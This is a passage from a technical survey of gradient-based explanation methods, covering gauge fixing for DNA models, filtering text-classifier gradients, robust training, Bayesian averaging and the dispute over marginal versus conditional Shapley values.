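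*Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a minimal example with one position and two letters, A and B. The model has a constant and one parameter per letter, and it predicts 0 for A and 2 for B. The parameters $(z, -z, 2-z)$, listed in the order constant, A, B, produce these predictions for any $z$. If we require the two letter parameters to sum to zero, the only solution is $(1, -1, 1)$. The constant is then the average prediction, and each letter's parameter is its deviation from that average.

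This zero-sum choice corresponds to the gradient correction. Another common choice, the wild-type gauge, subtracts the value of the letter in a reference sequence. In the earlier example, that gives $(0.5, 0.3, 0, -0.4)$, which estimates the effect of replacing G with each of the other letters. The manipulation above changes neither version, since both depend only on differences between letters. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) uses the zero-sum version to draw and compare explanations and the wild-type version to predict the effects of mutations.

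Even when the normal direction is known exactly, removing the normal part of the gradient doesn't determine which scores an explanation should display. An orthogonal projection gives the zero-sum version, in which a letter can have a nonzero score because it differs from the average. In the wild-type version, the letter that is present always scores zero.

### What the correction leaves in place

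The correction removes much less of the gradient than projection does for images. A random gradient has three quarters of its squared length inside the flat space, so subtracting the averages removes only the remaining quarter. Projection removes about 99% of the squared length on the 32 × 32 digit images with a 10-dimensional manifold.

The gradient that remains is not fixed by the network's predictions either. Valid one-hot inputs are isolated points inside the flat space, with nothing between G and A that counts as DNA. We can therefore add a term such as

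$$t\,x_{l,A}\,(1-x_{l,A}),$$

which is zero whether $x_{l,A}$ is 0 or 1. Where the letter is G, the term adds $t$ to the gradient entry for A. With $t = -0.8$, the gradient in the example becomes $(0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.0)$ and the corrected version becomes $(-0.2, 0.4, 0.1, -0.3)$. The corrected score of G has changed sign, although the network makes the same prediction as before for every DNA sequence that could exist. This is the same trick as the cubic term that hid gender from the bank's auditor.

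*In silico* mutagenesis replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and runs the network again after each change. This takes 600 runs for a sequence of 200 letters. Two networks that agree on all sequences get identical results, even if their input gradients differ.

Agreement on all sequences is a strong condition, though. There are about $10^{120}$ sequences of 200 letters, and a genome contains very few of them. Networks trained on natural DNA can agree on it and still respond differently to a mutation that no training sequence contains. The constraints that make a sequence biologically realistic are much tighter than the encoding rule that makes an input valid, and they are mostly unknown.

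In their review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) write that gradient correction and gauge fixing can reduce the noise that comes from leaving the space of valid sequences. But they warn that networks trained for accuracy can learn functions that are rough from one sequence to the next, which makes gradients unstable even when the network predicts new data well. Gradient correction doesn't smooth the function, because it only subtracts an average at each position.

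### Planted motifs and real binding sites

Many networks in genomics detect motifs, short patterns of letters to which particular proteins bind. Nobody has a complete list of the letters that matter in real DNA. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, by Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, therefore used 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters with motifs planted at known positions. The task was to distinguish sequences with at least three "core" motifs from sequences with other motifs.

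They trained 390 networks and kept the 327 with an AUROC above 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For each network, they divided the average attribution at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means that the ten highest attributions outside the motifs are larger, on average, than the attributions at the motif letters.

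The table shows the averages for four of the training setups. "Exponential" means the first layer uses an exponential function instead of a ReLU, and "noise" means the researchers added random noise to the training inputs. None of the four uses batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network.

| Training setup | AUROC | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ReLU | 0.974 | 0.78 |
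| Standard, exponential | 0.976 | 1.72 |
| Noise, ReLU | 0.982 | 0.94 |
| Noise, exponential | 0.980 | 2.49 |

Across all setups, the averages ranged from 0.47 to 2.98 and had no relation to accuracy. This shows that a network can predict well on new data without its explanation finding the right letters. The test compares networks with each other, not raw gradients with corrected ones, so it doesn't measure how much the correction helps.

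Planted motifs make this a stronger test than asking people which heatmap looks clearer. In the image study, people could prefer a sharp but misplaced heatmap, whereas here a sharp peak outside the motifs lowers the ratio. But like the retraining test on digits, this test measures whether an explanation highlights what matters in the data, so a faithful explanation of a network that responds to other letters would still get a low ratio. Checking for this would require mutating the highlighted letters outside the motifs and seeing whether the prediction changes.

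For real DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues measured consistency instead. If a network has learned real motifs, the same patterns should recur across its explanations of many sequences, while noise should not. One of their two measures averages corrected gradients over three neighboring positions and calculates how tightly the results cluster. It broadly tracked the signal-to-noise ratio on the artificial data.

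They then applied both measures to 26 networks that predict which stretches of DNA are physically accessible in 15 human cell lines. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent explanations. Among the individual networks they checked, those with higher consistency showed known motifs more clearly, though the researchers judged this by eye. They also point out that a network that learns a few motifs well can score higher on consistency than one that learns many.

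Seitz and colleagues provide more direct evidence about what remains after the correction. They took 50 human sequences containing TGAGTCA, the preferred binding site of a protein called AP-1, and explained a network's prediction for each. They subtracted the four-letter average at every position, put the explanations on the same scale and measured how far each was from the average of the 50. Even with the correction, plain gradients varied considerably more than explanations from the researchers' own method, SQUID.

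SQUID generates 100,000 variants of a sequence by mutating about 10% of its letters, records the network's prediction for each variant, and fits a simple model to the results. The model has one parameter for each letter at each position, plus a curve that lets the effect of mutations level off. That curve matters here because two mutations in the AP-1 site usually lowered the prediction to near its background level, so a third had little further effect.

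Because the researchers had already corrected the gradients, the encoding rule can't have caused the extra variation. Some of it is probably biological, since neighboring proteins can change how AP-1 binds, but Seitz and colleagues attribute much of it to irregularities in the network's function near each sequence. Consistency alone would be weak support for SQUID, because fitting a simple model to 100,000 variants smooths out real differences along with noise. But SQUID also predicted the effects of single-letter mutations better than the established methods did, which a smooth but wrong explanation wouldn't be expected to do.

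Koo co-wrote the original correction, both of these studies and the 2026 review, so most of this evidence comes from one laboratory.

*Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) tests seven attribution methods on 18,682 sequences in which a mutation led a network to predict that there was no translation initiation site, the place where a cell starts reading a gene to make a protein. A method passes on a sequence if its highest score falls in the mutated group of three letters (or, for mutations in the characteristic stretch around the start, anywhere in that stretch). The methods differed widely, and layer-wise relevance propagation found the mutation most often. Because the mutation changed the prediction, the network must have been sensitive to those letters, which could not be established by judging how a heatmap looks.

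### Filtering the explanations of text classifiers

Text has no simple rule like the one for DNA, and nobody knows which directions in the combined space of all the words' embeddings are normal to real text. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana try to recognize normal gradients without estimating $P$. They use two effects of leftover initial weights: normal gradients are large, and they are unrelated between networks that started from different random weights.

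Their theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a flat subspace with $\ell$ normal directions. Let $\tilde g_1$ and $\tilde g_2$ be the normal gradients of two independently trained networks at the same input. With $m$ hidden neurons in each network, the theorem states that

$$\Pr\left[\,|\tilde g_1\cdot\tilde g_2| \ge \frac{\sqrt{2\ell}}{D}\,\right] \le e^{-\ell/16} + 2e^{-m/2},$$

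from which they conclude that the cosine similarity is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$.

That is the right typical size, but the probability is too optimistic. The proof divides the product of the two gradients by $m^2$. It should divide by $m$, because the output weights must be $\pm1/\sqrt{m}$ to keep the gradients' length from shrinking as the network gets wider. The two normal gradients are then independent random vectors in $\ell$ dimensions. If half the neurons are active, the product of these gradients exceeds the threshold about 0.5% of the time, however wide the networks are. This error doesn't affect the method, which only requires the similarity to be usually small.

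The method picks out the words that matter most to a classifier's decision:

1. Compute the gradient for each word, and discard words whose gradient is longer than a threshold.
2. Train several more classifiers on the same data from different random weights, and compute their gradients for the remaining words.
3. For each word, average the absolute cosine similarity between the original classifier's gradient and those of the other classifiers.
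4. Report the ten words with the highest averages.

Unlike a projection, this keeps or drops whole words. The networks also have to share an embedding, because the coordinates of separately learned embeddings don't correspond. The contrast between signal and noise is weaker for one word than for a whole text. In the paper's first test, each word's embedding has 64 numbers. Two random vectors of that size have an average absolute similarity of about 0.1, whereas the average would be about 0.005 for random vectors in 26,000 normal directions.

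Melamed and Caruana tried the method on a classifier of IMDB film reviews. Each review is represented by 500 words of 64 numbers each, or 32,000 input values. In PCA, 6,000 components account for essentially all the variance, which they take as a sign that most directions are normal. However, shorter reviews are padded to 500 words, and 94 freely varying words would need about 6,000 dimensions. Padding alone could therefore explain the low dimension, in which case the actual words might have few normal directions. Melamed and Caruana acknowledge that they expect fewer normal directions once the padding is set aside.

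For a negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral, while the new method chose words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". The other test used a classifier that detects malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language network administrators use to automate tasks. Ranking by gradient length highlighted routine security settings at the start of a malicious script, while the new method highlighted the commands that download text from a remote server, decode it and run it. In the paper's examples, LIME and SHAP chose mostly neutral words or code.

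These choices are sensible, but the paper shows only one review and one script and reports no score over a larger set. It also evaluates the explanations by whether they contain what a person would expect to see, which has the same weakness as judging a heatmap by its clarity.

Both filters could remove the classifier's real reasons. Melamed and Caruana set the length threshold at a tenth of the largest gradient, so the word with the largest gradient never appears in the explanation, even if changing it would flip the prediction. The similarity filter favors what all the networks learned from the data, so it could miss a mistake that only the audited network makes. It also ignores signs, so two networks with exactly opposite gradients for a word count as agreeing perfectly.

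The paper describes a case where this would matter. A detector might recognize a malicious script by variable names that contain the word "harmful", and an attacker could evade it by renaming the variables. A security team would want an explanation to reveal that weakness, but the filters might hide it and show the download command instead. Renaming the variables and running the detector again would show which explanation was right. Repeating this check on a few hundred scripts, with randomly chosen words for comparison, would give the method a score, which it currently lacks.

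## Training methods that shrink the unconstrained part of the gradient

Projection changes the explanation but not the model. Another option is to train the model so that its raw gradient has only a small component normal to the data. Smaller initial weights and L2 regularization do this when the data lies in a flat subspace. When the data is curved, the normal directions change from point to point, so it makes more sense to penalize the network's response to input changes directly.

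Networks trained to resist small input perturbations often have gradients that look like the objects in the images, although they aren't trained to have such gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes that this happens because these networks respond less to changes that move an image away from the data distribution than to changes that keep it within the distribution.

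### Off-manifold robustness

Let $u$ be random noise whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Srinivas and colleagues call a model $\rho$-off-manifold robust at $x$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+(I-P)u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho.$$

The numerator measures the response to the normal part of the noise, and the denominator the response to all of it. They call the gradient $\rho$-aligned with the manifold if

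$$\frac{\lVert (I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} \le \rho.$$

This second ratio is 1 minus the square of the tangent fraction.

They prove that the two ratios are equal in the limit of small noise. To first order, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is $\nabla f\cdot u$. The entries of $u$ are independent, so the cross terms in the square of this product average to zero, leaving a mean of $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. For the normal part of the noise, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2\lVert(I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2$, and $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio.

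The theorem therefore describes one property in two ways but doesn't explain why training would produce it. With larger noise, the two ratios can differ because the network's slope changes between the original input and the noisy one.

### Why an even-handed penalty removes mostly the normal part

The simplest robust training method, gradient-norm regularization, adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ to the loss at every training point. This penalty treats all directions alike, but by Pythagoras it splits into

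$$\lambda\lVert P\nabla f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert(I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

Shrinking the tangent term makes the score change more slowly along the data, which eventually conflicts with fitting the labels. Shrinking the normal term never creates this conflict, because the extension theorem with $v=0$ gives a function with the same scores on the data and no normal gradient.

In the two-thermometer example, if the readings have a mean square of 1, minimizing the squared prediction error plus $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ gives both weights the value $1/(2+\lambda)$. Because the weights are equal, the normal part of the gradient is exactly zero for any positive $\lambda$. The tangent part shrinks gradually as $\lambda$ grows. When the room warms by one degree, the prediction rises by 0.95 with $\lambda=0.1$ and by 0.5 with $\lambda=2$.

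Srinivas and colleagues argue for the split but do not claim to prove it, because a real network may be unable to change one part of its gradient without changing the other. They also admit that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training has this effect.

The penalty can also remove gradient information that an auditor needs. A flexible model of the bank's applicants can lower the penalty if its output changes steeply between the two gender values and levels off at both, as the cubic term did earlier. By training for robustness, a bank could therefore end up with a discriminatory model whose gradient has only a small gender component, without intending to deceive anyone.

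### Too little robustness, enough and too much

To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods: gradient-norm regularization, noise added to the inputs, a penalty on how much noise changes the output, and adversarial training, which perturbs each training image to raise the loss before the network learns from it. They varied the strength of each method and estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers.

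They also compared the networks' gradients with a diffusion model's score (its log-density gradient) using LPIPS. LPIPS measures how similar two pictures look by comparing the activations they produce in an older image classifier. All the methods followed much the same pattern as their strength increased.

| Regime | Response to normal noise | Response to tangent noise | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion score |
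|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but still high | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Intermediate ("Bayes-aligned") | Below the tangent response | Roughly constant | Still high | Peaks |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops steeply | Falling |

The split penalty predicts this pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels also lost accuracy and similarity when the training was too strong.

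However, a network can reach the boundary of the intermediate regime while its gradient is still mostly normal. The measurements used tangent and normal steps of the same fixed length. For a short random step of length $r$, the average squared response is $r^2\lVert P\nabla f\rVert^2/d$ in tangent directions and $r^2\lVert(I-P)\nabla f\rVert^2/(D-d)$ in normal ones. These are equal when the tangent fraction is $\sqrt{d/D}$, the random baseline. With 128 tangent directions among 3,072, a network reaches the boundary when about 4% of its gradient's squared length is tangent.

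The same formula gives tangent fractions below chance for the weakly regularized networks, whereas Bordt and colleagues had measured fractions above chance on CIFAR-10. The steps may have been too long for the first-order formula to be accurate, or the results may differ because Bordt and colleagues trained their networks on images reconstructed by an autoencoder.

### The part of the data that matters for the label

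A direction can run along the data manifold and still be irrelevant to the prediction, as when only the background changes in a photo of a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a distractor, which is the largest set of pixels whose distribution is the same for every class, and a signal, which is the remaining pixels. The signal manifold is the manifold formed by the signal alone.

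They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one given the true distribution of every class. When all classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

If the distractor contributes the same vector $\delta$ to every class's term, its total contribution is $\delta - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\delta$. The probabilities add up to 1, so this contribution is zero and the gradient lies on the signal manifold. The paper's hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on this manifold.

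The theorem holds only if the distractor is also unrelated to the signal within each class, which the definition doesn't require. Suppose one pixel on an object records $r+b$, where $r$ depends on the class and $b$ is the lighting, and a background pixel records $b$ alone. The background pixel is a distractor because it carries no information about the class by itself. But the best classifier subtracts it from the object pixel to cancel the lighting, so the two pixels get gradients of equal size and opposite sign.

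In an experiment with a known distractor, the researchers placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This supports the hypothesis for a distractor that never changes shape.

Dividing the input into signal and distractor isn't always useful. Ordinary MNIST has no distractor, because the whole digit matters and the background is blank. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background often helps to identify the class. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole input is signal, even an ideal gradient may highlight all of it.

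The distinction also raises a problem for the paper's CIFAR-10 measurement, which uses a diffusion model's score as a stand-in for the ideal classifier's gradient, since nobody can compute that gradient. The score describes the whole image, including its background, whereas the ideal classifier's gradient should, according to the theory, ignore distractors. A gradient could therefore match the score better by including distractors.

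### What adversarial training does to the gradient

Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the gradient's mean tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68 on MNIST32, where the tangent space is known exactly. For a gradient with these fractions, the normal part shrinks from about 3.1 to 1.1 times the length of the tangent part. That is a large improvement, far more than multiplying by the input achieved, but more than half of the gradient's squared length is still in the normal part. Tangent fractions also rose on the other datasets they tested.

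They used $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the total length of the perturbation. Many researchers use $\ell_\infty$ attacks instead, which let every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. To first order, the worst such attack changes the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against it therefore penalizes that sum, which favors gradients with many entries near zero.

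*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. In the limit of many data points, many neurons and a small $\varepsilon$, a close variant of adversarial training selects an optimal classifier that minimizes the average sum plus a measure of the network's complexity. In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ training made gradients sparser even when it was too weak to reduce accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ training did not have this effect.

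A sparse gradient isn't always tangent to the data. In the forecasting example, where $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$, the tangent gradient is $(0.4, 0.2)$, whose entries add up to 0.6. The gradient $(0.5, 0)$ gives the same forecasts with a sum of only 0.5, so its penalty is lower, even though it has a normal part and gives $x_2$ no credit. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues doesn't address this because it assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, so there are no normal directions.

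Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied the drawbacks of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. They also tried blurring the activations of an early layer during this training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the plain gradient.

| Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
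|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Change in explanation relative to change in output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness, by removing top-ranked pixels (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On the other two datasets, adversarial training left the plain gradient's faithfulness score almost unchanged. Yet when Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students heatmaps from CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, the students' trust in the classifications rose from 2.02 for the standard networks to 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones on a five-point scale, evidently because the heatmaps were cleaner. The adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

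Clearer gradients can also help an attacker reconstruct private training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients used in such attacks generally had more recognizable structure in more robust models.

### Averaging over many networks

Another way to reduce the normal gradient is to average over networks whose normal gradients differ. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. This distribution, the posterior, combines a prior assumption about the weights with how well they fit the data. The network's prediction is the average of the predictions made with weights drawn from the posterior.

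Carbone and colleagues average heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation in the same way. They argue that the normal gradient then cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[(I-P)\nabla f(x,w)\big] = 0.$$

Their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, unlimited data from a manifold that is smooth almost everywhere, fully converged training and an uninformative prior. By the extension theorem, for every network that fits the data, there is another with the same scores on the data and the opposite normal gradient. Both fit the data equally well, so they have equal weight in the proof and their normal gradients cancel.

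For the normal gradients to cancel, the pairing of networks must also preserve probability, so that networks with one normal gradient are as likely, taken together, as those with the opposite one. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) make this point in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, where they describe the cancellation in their earlier work on loss gradients as a conjecture. They then prove the cancellation for infinitely wide networks when the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin.

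On such flat data, the posterior average of the normal gradient is zero for a network of any width if the first layer is fully connected and its weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and equal variance. Flipping the sign of the normal part $\hat w_i$ of every first-layer neuron's weights changes the sign of the normal gradient $\sum_i s_i\hat w_i$ but leaves the scores on the data and the prior probability the same. Opposite normal gradients are therefore equally probable under the posterior, so they cancel in the average.

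Each network in the average still has a large normal gradient, but averaging $n$ independent draws shrinks the normal part by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. In the earlier example, with a normal gradient of 0.67 and a tangent gradient of 0.2, averaging 100 networks would raise the tangent fraction from 0.29 to 0.95. Averaging ordinary networks trained from 100 different random starts should work just as well on flat data, since their leftover weights are also independent.

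Bortolussi and colleagues tested this on data along the line $x_1=x_2$. With 512 hidden neurons, an ordinary network had an average normal gradient of 0.123. A Bayesian network had one between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed level of label noise. The tangent gradients were between 1.2 and 1.5.

For images, Carbone and colleagues measured the stability of heatmaps rather than the normal gradient. They perturbed 500 test images per dataset and recorded how many of each heatmap's top-ranked pixels stayed the same. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Bayesian networks' heatmaps were considerably more stable than those of ordinary or adversarially trained networks, including under attacks aimed at the heatmap. In one MNIST example, the overlap was 0.68 for the Bayesian network and 0.46 for the ordinary one. The gain was modest on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the dataset being complex and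 too small to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

The related robustness experiments have not held up. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks on their predictions. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues found that the code applied the softmax twice and that numerical overflow set many gradients to zero, so the attacks often had no gradient to follow. After they fixed these errors, accuracy on attacked MNIST images fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.19%. They did not recheck the heatmap experiments, which also relied partly on attacks that follow an averaged gradient and should be repeated with the corrected attacks.

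The failed defense is consistent with the theorem. On flat data, the sign-flip argument shows that the average score is the same after a normal step $v$ as after $-v$, so the slope along $v$ is zero at the data point. The score can still fall on both sides, and a large enough perturbation can change the prediction.

### Robust training and deliberate manipulation

An auditor who trains the model, or can repeat the training, can use these methods to remove most of the arbitrary gradient. The methods offer much less protection when the owner hands over a finished model, because the owner can edit it after robust training, for instance by inserting the neurons that add any normal vector to a ReLU network's gradient on flat data.

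Adversarial training does not prevent someone from changing the gradients of a classifier's scores by adding the same function to every class's score. The training loss depends only on the probabilities at the original and perturbed inputs, and the added function leaves those probabilities unchanged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) instead describes the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers as resistant to arbitrary manipulation, on the grounds that the training loss depends directly on them.

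Even the difference between two scores isn't safe. Let $n$ be a normal direction of length 1, with $n\cdot x=b$ on the data, and add

$$a\,\sin\!\big(c\,(n\cdot x-b)/a\big)$$

to one class's score. With $a=0.01$ and $c=10$, this ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01 at any input, so adversarial training would hardly notice it. Yet it adds a normal gradient of length 10 at every data point. It would also mislead attacks that follow the gradient, which could make the model look more robust than it is.

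SmoothGrad would expose this trick because its noise covers many ripples, whose slopes average out. To evade SmoothGrad, the owner would need a slope that extends further from the data, but then small perturbations would change the score substantially, which a robustness test could reveal. An auditor should therefore run both tests and use attacks that don't depend on the gradient.

An auditor with independent data could also train a copy of the model to match its scores on real inputs while penalizing the copy's gradient. Anders and colleagues used the same kind of loss for manipulation, but here the target is a blank picture. For the two thermometers and a small penalty, the copy's weights would be close to $(0.5, 0.5)$ whatever the owner had done in the normal direction, and the auditor wouldn't have to estimate $P$. But for the bank, the penalty could flatten the copy's response to gender.

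## Should an explanation depend on behavior where there is no data?

Projection discards a gradient's information about inputs unlike the data, and gradient penalties remove the same information from the model itself. Whether this helps depends on the explanation's purpose. Some researchers hold that two models that agree on all the data should get the same explanation. Others hold that an explanation should describe the function the model computes, including where there is no data, because inputs shift after deployment and attackers deliberately choose inputs unlike the data.

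### The same-behavior condition

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* states the same-behavior view as a formal condition. Let $p$ be the distribution of inputs that the explanation is about. If two models give the same output on every input that can occur under $p$, they must receive identical attributions.

Four methods that replace input values and record how the forecast changes also break this condition on the forecasting models $f_1$ and $f_3$, as did the four gradient-based methods described earlier. Between $f_1$ and $f_3$, the score of $x_1$ rose from 0 to 0.20 under KernelSHAP, from 0 to 0.11 under TimeSHAP, from 0.01 to 0.20 under TS-MULE and from 1.27 to 1.80 under ShapTime.

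Three other methods, WinIT, FIT and Dynamask, try to keep the replaced values realistic, and they gave $x_1$ a score of 0 under both models. But they also missed a real dependence in the preprint's remaining model, $x_2 + 0.5x_1$, where the data has noise so that $x_1$ no longer determines $x_2$. WinIT and FIT still gave $x_1$ a score of 0, and Dynamask gave it 0.01. A method that always gave a score of 0 would satisfy the condition, so satisfying it isn't enough.

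The preprint therefore also requires an input to score zero if it is independent of the forecast once we know all the other inputs. This goes wrong when $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$. Either input alone then determines the forecast, so neither adds information once we know the other, and both must score zero. The preprint treats zero as the right answer only for $x_1$, but the data give no reason to treat $x_1$ differently from $x_2$.

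### When inputs leave the data

The two-thermometer example supports the other side. Suppose the model weights them 0.9 and 0.1. If thermometer 1 breaks and reads 10 degrees too high, the prediction is 9 degrees too high, but the same fault in thermometer 2 raises the prediction by only 1 degree. The raw gradient gives both errors correctly, while the tangent gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$ implies an error of 5 degrees in either case. An engineer with one spare thermometer would want the raw gradient when deciding which of the two to back up.

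The 0.9 is an accident of the initial weights and has nothing to do with temperature, but the prediction will still be off by 9 degrees. A better reason to doubt the gradient is that it describes only very small steps. The ripple from the previous section has a large normal gradient but barely changes the score. For a neural network, someone who cares about broken thermometers should test the model on broken readings instead of relying on the gradient.

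An explanation that shows only the tangent part of the gradient also leaves out evidence that the model may be open to attack. A large normal part is a sign that a small change to the input could flip the prediction.

Some of this disagreement is about which inputs $p$ should contain. The preprint takes $p$ to be the distribution the model meets in deployment, which in practice means whatever is in the evaluation set. If thermometers sometimes break in deployment, then broken readings belong in $p$, and models with different weights no longer agree on every input in it. Adding such readings doesn't help with attackers, whose inputs follow no distribution known in advance. The preprint also leaves open how much an explanation would change under reasonable changes to $p$.

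### The same dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values score features by comparing predictions with and without them. The idea comes from game theory. Features join a team one at a time in random order, and each feature's score is the average rise in the team's value $v$ when it joins. With two features, feature 1 gets

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

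Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when we know only the features in $S$. The model still needs a value for each missing feature, and the dispute is about where to get it. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values draw the missing features from the whole dataset regardless of the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from records that match the known features.

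Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with a duplicated feature to argue for marginal values. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model is $f = x_1$. At the input $(1, 1)$, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the conditional $v(\{2\})$ is 1 instead of the average output of 0.5. Feature 2 therefore gets credit, although the model does not use it.

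| Model | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $f = x_2$ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the output. If someone changes $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output of $f = x_1$ stays the same, however strongly the two features are related in the real world.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the best example on the other side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional values hardly changed.

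A defender of marginal values can answer that zero is correct, since changing only the sex on a record no longer affects the output. But the model in this example would also pass the simple audit that would have caught the bank, which is to change only the gender on an application. Almost everyone gets the same prediction as before, presumably because other features carry the same information. In Frye and colleagues' terms, conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, while marginal values measure how much it depends on the feature as it appears in the formula.

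Another of their experiments is less convincing. They generated records of 20 features that normally agree except for noise, and made outliers by flipping the first five. A detector found every outlier. Marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values produced far fewer errors. The marginal calculation mixes features from different records, which creates new outliers that the detector correctly flags. The "correct" explanation therefore describes how the researchers made the outliers rather than what the detector computes.

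As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional values approach a description of how the features predict the label in the data. Frye and colleagues confirmed this on a drug-use survey by retraining a model on each of the 1,024 subsets of 10 features. They present this as an advantage, which it is for studying the data. It is a limitation for explaining a model, because any two models that predict the true probabilities get the same explanation, however differently they work.

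### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither kind of value is always right. It recommends marginal values for an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression on real loans, then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal values.

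That result was almost inevitable, because for a linear score with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the amount the score drops when feature $i$ moves to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature and leave the rest alone, which is the point in dispute.

For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues recommend conditional values. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A sparse regression tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread credit across the group, and so found more of the 40. Marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to elastic net, a regression with an added $L_2$ penalty that spreads the weights. The same kind of penalty gave the two thermometers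 equal weight. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours.

In a model of five-year mortality, conditional values also gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't one of the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help an auditor detect when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

Practitioners also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because marginal ones can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), however, analysts found a third version clearest. It draws every missing feature independently, which produces even less realistic inputs. The version they found clearest may not be the one that describes the model best.

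### A compromise between marginal and conditional values

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which fills in missing features the marginal way but discards any combination outside a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X\in Z\big].$$

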